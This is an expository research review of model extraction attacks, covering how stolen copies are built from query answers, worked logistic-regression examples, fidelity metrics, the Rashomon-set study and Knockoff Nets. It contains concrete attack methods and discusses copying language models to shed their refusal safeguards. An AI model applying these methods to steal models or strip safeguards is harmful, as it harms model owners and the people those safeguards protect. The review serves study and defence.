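# Open research questions in model extraction: stealing neural networks and defending against it

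## What model extraction is and how an attack works

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a machine learning model by sending it inputs and learning from its outputs. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface. A customer sends in a photograph, a row of figures or a question, and gets back a class, a probability or a passage of text, without seeing the inside of the model. But anyone who saves enough of these exchanges can use them to try to build a second model that behaves the same way.

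The *target model* is the model the attacker wants to copy, and can use but not inspect. The *substitute model* is the copy. A *query* is one input sent to the target and the answer it returns, and the *query budget* is the number of queries the attacker can make before money, the service's limits or the risk of detection stops them. Much of the evidence concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers.

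### What extraction is not

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. An intruder who breaks into a company's network and copies the file of weights has the model itself, and the defence against that is ordinary computer security. An extraction attacker sends only the kind of queries the service exists to answer, without breaking into the network. Side-channel attacks lie somewhere between the two. Batina and colleagues, for instance, recovered a network's weights by measuring the power that a chip drew while running it. Such attacks require access to the hardware, which is one reason Oliynyk and colleagues leave them out of their comparison.

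Some attacks on models target the training data. The attacker wants to know whether a certain person's record was in the training set, or what that person's face looks like, and does not want a working copy of the model for its own sake. Prompt stealing targets the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's text when building an application on a language model. A successful attack reveals those instructions but does not copy the model's abilities.

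Distillation is harder to separate from extraction, because the technique can be identical. It means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and engineers routinely do it with their own models to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that these engineers can usually inspect the teacher's internals and use its original training data. Without those advantages, the student has only the teacher's outputs to learn from, and the method is the same as a standard extraction attack. The only difference is whether the teacher's owner has given permission, which can't be determined from the mathematics. This matters because AI companies now accuse competitors of training on their models' outputs without permission.

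### Why anyone would do it

The most obvious motive for extracting a model is to avoid the cost of developing one. A good model takes data, computing time and many failed attempts, and a copy needs much less of each. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a more modest version, in which a customer who expects to use a model heavily pays for a few queries, builds a substitute and stops paying. If the owner meant to recover the cost of training through query fees, the business fails.

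Other attackers want the copy so they can test attacks on it before trying them on the original model. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call this reconnaissance, rather than theft, in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A spammer, for example, can privately test any number of messages on a copy of a spam filter and send only the ones that get through. Attackers can also use a copy to develop adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a model err, because an example that fools a close copy will often fool the original too.

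Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries an attacker can save by extracting a model before trying to recover its training data. They used a known attack that reconstructs recognisable faces from the outputs of a face recognition model, in this case one trained on pictures of 40 people. The attack needs about 20,600 queries per face when run directly against the target, or about 800,000 for all 40. The researchers instead spent 41,216 queries extracting the model, then reconstructed the faces from their own copy, with results that looked the same. Extraction and the recovery of training data are different attacks, but extracting the model first can reduce the queries needed for recovery by a factor of about twenty.

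Attackers may also want to copy a language model to escape its safeguards. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and add filters around them. The filters stay on the developer's servers, and a substitute learns to refuse only as far as its own training teaches it to, so an attacker might get much of the ability without the safeguards. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects cheap copying with WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots for criminal use, but only in passing and by relying on other people's work. The reasoning behind the motive is sound enough, but this is weak evidence that anyone has copied a model for this purpose.

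### What comes back from a query

How much an attacker learns from one query depends on the form of the answer. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes. For a given picture, the network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class, say 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The service can return the logits, the three probabilities (a *soft label*), or just the class "cat" (a *hard label*). Some services return only the top few probabilities.

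Logits carry a little more information about the network than probabilities do, because adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Oliynyk and colleagues still treat the two as one kind of answer.

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. If the service returns only the finished text, the customer gets something like a long string of hard labels, each drawn from a distribution the customer cannot see.

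### The attack loop

Most attacks run in a loop. The attacker sends chosen inputs to the target model and trains a substitute model on those inputs paired with the target's outputs. The attacker then uses the substitute to choose the next inputs, and repeats the process until the budget runs out or the substitute is good enough.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a version called adaptive retraining, which divides a budget of *m* queries over *r* rounds. In the first round, the attacker sends *m/r* random inputs and trains a substitute on the answers. In each later round, the attacker picks *m/r* inputs that the current substitute is least certain about, those near the boundary where its answer changes from one class to another, and retrains it with the new answers added. Inputs far from any boundary would mostly confirm what the substitute already gets right.

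Some published attacks query the target with data of the same kind as its training data, others use unrelated pictures, and some generate their inputs without any real data. This choice can matter more than the number of queries. The model that Jagielski and colleagues attacked reads digits in small colour photographs with 97.36% accuracy (the share of test inputs it gets right). A substitute trained only on 250 answered queries reached 79.25%. With the same 250 queries, accuracy rose to 95.82% when the substitute also learned from the rest of the photographs, using a method that guesses the missing labels. But those photographs were the target's own training set with the labels removed, and few real attackers would have that.

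The attacks described so far learn a copy from examples, and they work on almost any kind of model because the attacker doesn't need to know how the target works inside. The other family of attacks solves for the weights. The attacker knows or guesses the formula that the target computes, treats each answer as an equation, and works back to the numbers in the formula. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) applies this approach to deep networks, treating them as mathematical functions that can be analysed without any knowledge of machine learning. The approach is easiest to understand on a much simpler model.

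### Logistic regression, worked through

Logistic regression is a common method for yes-or-no classification. The model takes *d* numbers, the features, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant *b* called the bias, and converts the sum into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. The conversion runs just as well backwards:

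ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + b

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the answer, which an attacker can compute from *p*. The right-hand side is linear in the unknown weights and bias, so each soft label gives one linear equation. There are *d* weights and one bias, so an attacker can recover them all with *d* + 1 queries that give independent equations.

Take a target with two features that returns 0.622 at the input (0, 0), 0.818 at (1, 0) and 0.378 at (0, 1). At (0, 0) both features vanish, and the log-odds, ln(0.622 / 0.378), or about 0.5, are the bias. At (1, 0) the log-odds are 1.5, which is w₁ + b, so w₁ = 1. At (0, 1) they are −0.5, which is w₂ + b, so w₂ = −1. The attack is over after three queries, and the substitute now gives the target's answer on every possible input, including inputs that nobody has ever sent. (The queries are "suitable" if no equation follows from the others.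 Three inputs on one straight line, such as (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), would fix the bias and the sum w₁ + w₂, and never the two weights separately.)

Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on models that they had trained on standard data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy agreed with its target on all the inputs they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At the price Google then charged, an attack cost under ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on how many records the model was trained on. The researchers also copied models from Amazon's live service, which they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. Copying one of these took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, including finding out how the service transformed its inputs.

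An owner might respond by giving less exact answers. The three figures in the example already contain some rounding, and rounding them further moves the solution away from the true values of 0.5, 1 and −1:

| Answers at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Bias | Weight w₁ | Weight w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.622, 0.818, 0.378 | 0.498 | 1.005 | −0.996 |
| 0.62, 0.82, 0.38 | 0.490 | 1.027 | −0.979 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.981 | −0.811 |

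With rounding to one decimal place, the copy starts to make different decisions from the target. At the input (1, 1.6) the target's probability is 0.475, a "no", while the copy's is 0.522, a "yes". Even so, the copy is close to the target after only three very crude answers. Rounding leaves the most uncertainty about the log-odds when the probability is near 0 or 1. A probability rounded to 0.99 could mean log-odds anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3, while one rounded to 0.50 means log-odds within 0.02 of zero. An attacker can choose inputs with middling probabilities and send extra queries so that some of the rounding errors cancel. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on a version of the model with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals did not weaken the attack. Rounding to two or three did, but the attack still did far better than one using hard labels.

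The calculation fails if the model returns only hard labels. The three queries now return yes, yes and no, which shows only that *b* and w₁ + b are positive and w₂ + b is not. Infinitely many models fit those answers, so the attacker has to search for the boundary instead. The answer changes from yes to no somewhere between (0, 0) and (0, 1), and each query at the midpoint halves the interval containing the change. Ten such queries locate the change, at (0, 0.5), to within a thousandth. A similar search upwards from (1, 0) finds another boundary point at (1, 1.5), and the boundary is the straight line through the two points.

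Hard labels can reveal only the decision boundary. A model with weights 2 and −2 and bias 1 has the same boundary as the target and returns the same "yes" or "no" everywhere, but its probability at (0, 0) is 0.731, while the target's is 0.622. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) developed this kind of search for linear classifiers with any number of features. It sets one weight to 1 or −1 and measures the others relative to it. The paper was written with spam filters in mind, and a spammer cares only which side of the boundary a message falls on.

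Withholding the probabilities increases the number of queries an attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with Lowd and Meek's method, fifty times as many as when the model returned probabilities. Adaptive retraining took 827 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the target on more than 99% of tested inputs. At 2016 prices, the cost of either attack would not have deterred anyone.

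The method is much harder to apply to neural networks. Even one small hidden layer makes the equations nonlinear, so the attacker has to approximate a solution by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks. Solving for the weights then starts to resemble training a copy, and gradient descent can settle on a wrong solution. With soft labels, Tramèr and colleagues still got above 99.9% agreement on networks of 20 hidden units, using 5,410 queries on average. With hard labels they used 108,200 queries and reached 99.16%, and choosing the queries cleverly gave little benefit over choosing them at random. These networks had about a thousand weights each, whereas the image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues copied from in their largest experiment had 193 million parameters.

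Most research on extraction addresses one of two questions. The first is how closely a model's answers determine the model, and how many queries it takes to recover it, when the target is a deep network or a language model, which is too complex to recover with a short formula. The second is how much an owner can make the answers less precise, withhold them or limit their number before honest customers lose what they are paying for.

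## What counts as a faithful copy

Doubling the weights and bias in the logistic regression example changed the model's probabilities but none of its decisions. The doubled model is a perfect copy for a spammer, who needs only the decisions, but a poor one for an insurer who sets prices from the probabilities. We therefore need to define closeness before asking how closely an attacker can copy a model.

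### Four measures

Let f be the target and g the substitute. Researchers use four measures:

accuracy = Pr[ g(x) = y ], where x is an input from the task and y is its correct answer

fidelity = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ], where x comes from a chosen distribution of inputs

functional equivalence: g(x) = f(x) for every possible x

transferability = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) ], where x′ is a slightly altered x that already changes g's answer

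The definitions of accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence follow Jagielski and colleagues, and that of transferability follows Oliynyk and colleagues. For functional equivalence, f(x) and g(x) mean the whole output, including any probabilities, while for the other measures they mean only the chosen class. The doubled model therefore has 100% fidelity without being functionally equivalent to the target. In practice, researchers estimate fidelity as the fraction of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer.

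Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. If the target labels a fox as a dog, the substitute can't both match the target and label the fox correctly. To be more accurate than the target, a substitute must disagree with it on some inputs.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. Jagielski and colleagues note that the natural choice is the kind of data the model was built for, but an attacker who wants to build adversarial examples cares about fidelity on slightly altered inputs. A functionally equivalent copy has 100% fidelity whichever inputs are tested.

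Even a functionally equivalent copy need not have the target's weights. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers unchanged, as does reordering the units in a layer. An attacker can't tell these versions apart by querying them, so Jagielski and colleagues treat identical weights as an impossible goal.

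Transferability is the hardest of the four to compare between papers. The result depends on how the researcher builds the adversarial examples and how large a change they allow, since larger changes fool the target more easily. Oliynyk and colleagues collected the settings from twelve papers, and the largest permitted change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9.

### Why nobody can check equivalence in general

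Researchers can estimate fidelity from a sample of inputs, but functional equivalence requires the copy to match the original on every input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights. A fast method that always worked would therefore also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution.

Their proof uses one of those problems, subset sum: given a list of numbers, does any selection from it add up to a target total? Take the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the total 12. The first network always returns 0. The second has four on/off inputs, one for each number, and three hidden units that each receive *s*, the sum of the numbers switched on. It returns:

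ReLU(s − 11.5) + ReLU(s − 12.5) − 2 × ReLU(s − 12)

This is 0.5 when *s* is 12, and 0 when *s* is any other whole number. The two networks agree on 15 of the 16 possible inputs and differ only when 3 and 9 are switched on. Anyone who can tell whether the networks are equivalent can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. It's easy to try every combination of four numbers, but a hundred numbers have more than 10^30 combinations.

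A second proof shows that extraction can require a very large number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that return zero except inside a small box defined by *k* of the input's features. If each feature can take *p* values, there are *p*^*k* possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out only one. With five pixels of 256 levels each, the attacker might need about 1.1 trillion queries to extract a network with only 15 hidden units.

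These worst cases use networks that nobody would train for a real task. The same researchers recovered the weights of ordinary networks with one hidden layer by making assumptions that exclude such cases. Their copies of digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters agreed with the targets on all 10,000 test images, and at 100,000 parameters they disagreed on two. Even perfect agreement on a test set doesn't prove equivalence, because the two subset-sum networks would agree on any test set that omitted the one input where they differ.

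### Why a trained copy stops short

Most attackers train a substitute instead of solving for the weights. Training is partly random because the network starts from random weights, sees the data in random order, and runs on graphics chips that can round the same calculation slightly differently each time. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this randomness matters using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the target's own training images and full details of its training, then varied the sources of randomness.

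| Inputs | Target's starting weights and data order | Different starting weights and data order |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Even when the copies had the target's starting weights and data order, which left only the chips' rounding to chance, their fidelity (the share of test images on which they gave the target's answer) did not exceed 93.7%. Most of the disagreement was on unusual images. On roughly the most typical half, nearly all of the 90 models the researchers trained gave the target's answer.

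The paper concludes that an attacker with the exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity, but that limit applies to this data set and training method. In another of its experiments, a copy of a model that reads digits in photographs reached 97.61% fidelity after 4,000 queries. The broader claim that training does not reach 100% fidelity has more support. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested student and teacher image classifiers with the same design, and their agreement always fell short of 100%.

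Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof that the number of examples needed to learn a random deep network can grow exponentially with its depth if the learner uses only noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does. The proof does not set a limit for trained networks, because they are not random.

### What a fidelity score can hide

Two models that are each 90% accurate on the same inputs can have a fidelity, or rate of agreement, anywhere from 80% to 100%. Suppose each is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs. If they make the same 100 mistakes, they agree on all 1,000. If their mistakes fall on entirely different inputs, they agree on only 800. With more than two classes, they could also fail on the same 100 inputs but give different wrong answers, and agree on 900.

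Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of inputs by chance, because both are usually right. If there are only two classes, they also agree whenever both are wrong, which adds another 1%, so a fidelity of 82% would mean very little. Accuracy in the clothing experiment was about 90%, so the 93.4% fidelity there looks less impressive when compared with chance agreement.

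Two simple methods separate copying from competence. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) introduces *joint accuracy*, the share of inputs that both models get right. Subtracting it from fidelity leaves the share on which both give the same wrong answer, which ranges from zero to 10% in the example above. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) instead uses a control, a second student trained in the same way but on the outputs of an independent teacher. If this student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from all of them being good at the task.

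A copy can also have high average fidelity but low fidelity on a small group. For example, a copy with 98% fidelity on 1,000 people disagrees with the target on 20 of them. If 40 of the 1,000 belong to a minority group and all 20 disagreements are in that group, the copy matches the target on only half of the group. More generally, if the share of disagreements is *d* and the group makes up a share *g* of the data, agreement within the group can be as low as 1 − *d*/*g*, or zero if *d* is larger than *g*. For a group that makes up 4% of the data, even 99% fidelity guarantees only 75% agreement within the group.

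### Many copies with nearly the same score

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, tested whether copies with similar fidelity behave alike. Their starting point is the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that do about as well as some reference model:

S = { h : R(h) < R(h₀) + ε }

Here h₀ is the reference model, R is the average error on the data, and ε is the extra error allowed. In this study, h₀ is a substitute extracted from a target. The queries cover only some inputs, so many different substitutes can fit the target's answers about equally well.

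Nobody can list every such model for a neural network, so Baltz and colleagues sampled them using dropout, which switches off a random fraction of a network's units. They trained one target per data set and extracted it once with each of two attacks. Knockoff Nets adjusts its queries based on the target's answers. The other attack, which they call prediction-API stealing, trains the substitute on the probabilities the target returns. They then applied dropout to each substitute at ten rates from 1% to 10%, drawing 5,000 versions at each rate.

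The seven data sets covered three kinds of task. Three contained US census survey data for predicting a person's income, employment and whether they had moved house in the past year. Three contained medical images: breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The last contained sentences from financial news labelled by sentiment. For this one, the researchers drew only 500 versions per rate because the model took more computation to run. The target and substitute always had the same design, which favours the attacker.

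The study measures disagreement in two main ways:

discrepancy = the largest share of inputs on which any single version disagrees with h₀

ambiguity = the share of inputs on which at least one version disagrees with h₀

A third measure, Rashomon Capacity, describes how widely the versions' probabilities spread for the same input. For the census tasks, Baltz and colleagues also compared results for white and Black people on four fairness measures. *Statistical parity* is the gap between the two groups' shares of "yes" predictions. *Equal opportunity* is the same gap among people whose correct answer is yes, and *predictive equality* is the gap among those whose correct answer is no. *Equalised odds* is the sum of those last two gaps.

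The table shows four of the tasks, with both attacks combined. The ambiguity and discrepancy figures for the census tasks cover dropout rates up to 3%, and those for X-rays cover all ten rates.

| Task | Fidelity to target | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | mostly above 85% | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employment | above 94% | 28–65% | 4–5% |
| Moved house | above 94% | 40–100% | near 0% |
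| Chest X-rays | about 96% | 30–74% | below 4.4% |

Similarly, on the financial sentences, fidelity stayed between 92% and 95%, while ambiguity rose from about 14% at the lowest dropout rate to 87% at the highest under Knockoff Nets. Copying worked less well on the breast ultrasounds, where fidelity was about 81% and ambiguity passed 80%.

The ambiguity figures are less alarming than they sound because they combine the disagreements of thousands of versions, and an attacker normally uses one. If 5,000 versions were tested on the same 5,000 people, and each differed from the reference on a different person, ambiguity would be 100%, even though each version agreed with the reference on 99.98% of people. This is how the house-moving task can have ambiguity of up to 100% and a discrepancy near zero. Discrepancy is more informative about any one copy, and for X-rays no version differed from the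 reference on more than 4.4% of images. Ambiguity measures how many people's results could depend on which copy the attacker has.

The fairness results are harder to assess because the paper plots them without giving numbers. Its results section reports wide variation for income and employment and little for moving house, but its discussion lists income and moving house as the tasks with the most variation. The evidence suggests that copies with similar fidelity can treat groups differently, but it doesn't establish by how much.

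Baltz and colleagues call their estimate conservative because dropout explores only networks close to one substitute, and a less well-informed attacker would probably get more varied copies. But the estimate could also be too high, because dropout damages a finished network and some of the resulting versions might never come out of an actual attack. The study also applies dropout only to the substitutes. Applying it to the targets as well would show how much of the variation comes from extraction and how much would appear in any neural network.

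### Which attackers need a closer copy

Baltz and colleagues conclude that high fidelity doesn't make a stolen model interchangeable with its target, and they question whether high fidelity is enough to show a serious loss of intellectual property. Their conclusion about interchangeability is well supported. Whether the loss is serious depends on the attacker's purpose. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020), a cleverhans blog post about the Jagielski paper, says an attacker has to settle that purpose before choosing a method.

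An attacker who wants to stop paying fees or sell a competing product mainly needs accuracy. If a copied X-ray model is right as often as the target, its buyers have little reason to care that it makes mistakes on different patients than the target does. The attacker can also test the copy on labelled data, including for fairness, and train another if the results are bad. Having many near-equal copies to choose from could even help. The owner's loss is real in this case, whatever the ambiguity score. Someone copying a language model to escape its safeguards likewise needs its ability rather than its exact answers.

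The differences matter more for adversarial examples, which usually lie near a decision boundary, where a copy's output is most likely to differ from the target's. In the clothing experiment, fidelity dropped from 93.4% on ordinary test images to 67.1% on adversarial ones. A spammer who can send thousands of messages may not mind if a third of them fail, but an attacker who gets only one attempt would. Baltz and colleagues did not measure transferability. Jagielski and colleagues measured it for the networks whose weights they had recovered directly, and found that every adversarial example that fooled the copy also fooled the target.

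Privacy attacks can require an even closer copy. Some methods for determining whether a person's record was in the training data rely on the model's confidence, which a copy can get wrong even if it matches every label. Rashomon Capacity is more relevant to this attacker than fidelity. Studying what the target's internal units have learned requires functional equivalence, or something very close to it.

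The study's warning applies most strongly to researchers or regulators who copy a model to check it for discrimination. They want to know how the target treats a particular group, and a copy with 98% fidelity could be wrong about half of that group, as in the example of the 40 people. The copy might look fair when the target is not, or the reverse.

### Fidelity for models that write text

It's easy to check whether two classifiers agree, because each gives one answer from a short list. Language models are harder to compare because they can word the same answer in many ways, and a model that samples its words from a distribution may give different outputs for the same prompt.

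Exact match is the strictest test, and even a close copy is likely to fail it on long answers. If a copy picks the same token as the target 99% of the time, independently at each step, the chance that a 200-token answer matches in full is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Exact match also counts a harmless change of wording as a failure. It suits short answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. For longer text, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls exact match impractical and recommends comparing cross-perplexity, which measures how low a probability one model assigns to the other's text.

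Another option is to compare the wording or meaning of the two answers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and a measure based on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. BLEU penalises paraphrases, while embeddings allow for them but can miss a small change that matters, such as 5 milligrams becoming 50. The paper found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between how often students agreed with their teachers and how well they performed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found a strong link between fidelity and the benefit of distillation in image classifiers, so the relationship may depend on the task or the kind of model.

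The most detailed comparison uses the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

P(v) is the target's probability for token *v*, Q(v) is the copy's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Researchers average it over many positions in a text.

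A copy can have a small KL divergence from its target and still write different text. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the target gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the copy gives 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is only 0.0008, but the most likely token has changed. If the target gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the copy gives 0.51 and 0.49, the divergence is 0.62, but the most likely token is the same.

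*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) studied how KL divergence relates to changes in the top token, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered versions of language models. The share of top tokens that changed rose with the divergence, but the rate depended on the text. At the same divergence, fewer top tokens changed on school maths problems than on ordinary prose, because a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence on the maths problems. KL figures from different kinds of text therefore can't be compared directly. The exact relationship might not hold for stolen copies, since the study used altered versions of known models.

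KL divergence has two other drawbacks. It requires the target's full probabilities, which the owner has but a customer who receives only text does not. Researchers also usually compute it by giving both models the same preceding text at every step, so it can miss how differences build up in normal use. There, each model continues from its own words, and one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

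Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, avoid most of these problems because they have correct answers. Comparing the two models' total scores is the simplest approach, but it has the same weakness as comparing the accuracy of classifiers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, trained copies of a language model with 70 billion parameters using several methods and 1,000 queries each. Two copies averaged 61.10% and 61.05% accuracy across six benchmarks, but scored 0.337 and 0.073 on a scale that compares the meaning of their answers with the target's. The second copy had learned only from the final answers extracted from the target's replies, while the first had learned from the full replies. Both started from a smaller model that could already answer questions, so a good benchmark total need not have come from the target.

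Comparing individual answers tells us more than comparing totals. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting *flips*, the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between two versions of a model. This catches changes that cancel out in the total, but it doesn't register a switch from one wrong answer to another, or adjust for the agreement we would expect by chance. An older measure called error consistency makes that adjustment:

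k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For two models with 90% accuracy, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so *k* is 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions and −0.11 if they never fail on the same question.

Error consistency still treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues proposed a replacement called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It uses the same formula but defines c_obs as the probability that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA therefore accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident the model is.

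CAPA was designed to study how similar models judge and train one another, and when it is used to measure copying, a perfect copy can score zero. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question. When the model is compared with itself, the observed agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The expected agreement is also 0.68, so the score is zero. A low CAPA score therefore doesn't show that two models differ, though a high one does show that they share mistakes.

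Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading language models become more alike as the models improve, so even many shared mistakes do not prove that one model was trained on another. Researchers need to compare the suspected copy with an independent model of similar ability, as in the 2021 control for image classifiers.

Liu and colleagues report accuracy, similarity to the target's answers and repetitiveness as three separate scores, and no attack in their study ranked first on all three. Keeping the scores separate seems sensible, since attackers' needs differ. But an average similarity score can hide disagreement on particular topics or groups of users, as fidelity can for a classifier. The only language model that Baltz and colleagues tested was a classifier of financial sentences, so their results don't show how much copies of a chatbot with nearly equal scores would differ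 on the same question.

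## Why published attacks are hard to compare

Two papers can use the same measure of closeness and still be impossible to rank, because their attackers started with different advantages. One attacker might have half of the target's training pictures and see every probability, while another has no pictures and sees only hard labels. Oliynyk and colleagues tried to sort out these differences in their review of 47 papers on image classifiers. Few of the papers stated what the attacker was assumed to know, and some described one attacker but tested another, so the reviewers had to infer most of the assumptions from the experiments.

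### Twenty-four kinds of attacker

The review classifies attackers by their data, the answers they receive, and whether they know the target's architecture (the design of the network). It distinguishes four levels of data:

- original data, from the same distribution as the target's training set
- related data, which suit the same task but come from elsewhere, such as someone else's bird photographs for a bird classifier
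- unrelated data
- no real data at all, which researchers call a data-free attack

The answers can be hard labels, soft labels, or explanations. An explanation is a map of the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer, and some services return one along with the label or probabilities. Finally, the substitute can have the same architecture as the target or a different one. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, and Oliynyk and colleagues argue that comparing attacks only makes sense within the same combination.

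Few attacks pass that test. The fullest cell of the grid, for attacks that use unrelated data, hard labels and a different architecture, holds at most 11 papers. The count is uncertain because two of them don't make clear what the attacker knows about the architecture. Six cells are empty, and more than half of all cells hold three papers or fewer. Most of the empty cells are for attacks that use explanations of the model's predictions. No paper in the review combined explanations with related or unrelated pictures, although existing evidence suggests that explanations reveal more than probabilities do.

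Researchers have mostly studied attackers who know little. This makes sense for showing that a threat is serious, because an attack that needs less information works against more services. But defences should also be tested against the strongest plausible attacker, and researchers have published fewer attacks of that kind. Related data is the least studied of the four levels, even though Oliynyk and colleagues think it may be the most realistic for image classifiers. Someone copying a bird classifier, for example, can easily find photographs of birds.

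Two results in the same cell aren't necessarily comparable. One attack may be on a model that reads handwritten digits and the other on a model that recognises traffic signs. A fair comparison also needs the same test pictures and target models of similar accuracy.

### Small pictures and familiar networks

The 47 papers used more than 20 data sets to train their targets, but a few small, easy ones dominate:

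| Data set | Contents | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs in 10 classes | 38 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | small pictures of clothing | 18 |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 15 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs in 100 classes | 8 |

All but two papers used CIFAR-10 or one of the two MNIST sets. Success on these datasets may not carry over to harder tasks. Attacks generally do better on MNIST than on the others. One method, which queries the target with random noise, copied MNIST classifiers but failed on CIFAR-10.

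The choice of networks is similarly narrow. The most common target is ResNet-34, used in 20 papers, and the most common substitute is the smaller ResNet-18, used in 22. AlexNet and LeNet, two much older designs, are each targets in nine papers. Thirteen papers used custom target networks, which are harder for others to reproduce, and six omitted at least some details of the target. None of the 47 papers attacked a vision transformer, although vision transformers were among the best-performing models on CIFAR-10 when Oliynyk and colleagues wrote their review.

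Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many used between 10,000 and 50,000. A second cluster, above a million queries, comes from data-free attacks. Very few results fall between 50,000 and 100,000 queries or between 500,000 and a million, so it's hard to combine papers into a curve of accuracy against queries.

The biggest gap in reporting is pre-training. Engineers often start with a network already trained on a large public collection of images, then adjust it for their own task. Only 7 of the 47 papers state whether the target started this way, and 18 state whether the substitute did. Of those 18, nine trained the substitute from scratch, seven used a pre-trained network and two tried both. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore had to leave pre-training out of the grid. Adding it as a yes-or-no question about the substitute would have doubled the number of cells to 48 and spread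 the same papers more thinly.

### Knockoff Nets: copying with unrelated pictures

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, asked whether someone could copy a classifier without knowing what it was for. Their attacker sends in pictures and gets back probabilities, but doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what the classes mean. The attack has three steps:

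1. Choose a large pool of pictures. One of the pools was ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.
2. Send pictures from the pool to the target and save the probabilities it returns.
3. Take a network pre-trained on ImageNet and adjust it until its probabilities match the saved ones.

A bird classifier given a photograph of a lorry still divides its probability among bird species. This output is useless to a customer, but it contains information about how the network responds to shapes and colours, so an attacker can use it to train a substitute model.

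The attacker can pick pictures from the pool at random or use an adaptive method that learns which of the pool's categories to favor. A category becomes more likely to be picked again if its pictures earn a higher reward than the recent average. The reward is higher when the target is confident about the pictures, when they bring out a variety of classes, and when the substitute gets them wrong. Rewarding confidence is the opposite of the approach in adaptive retraining, the method Tramèr and colleagues used, which looks for inputs near a decision boundary. An attacker who knows nothing about the task first needs to find pictures that resemble the target's training data, and high confidence is a clue that a picture does.

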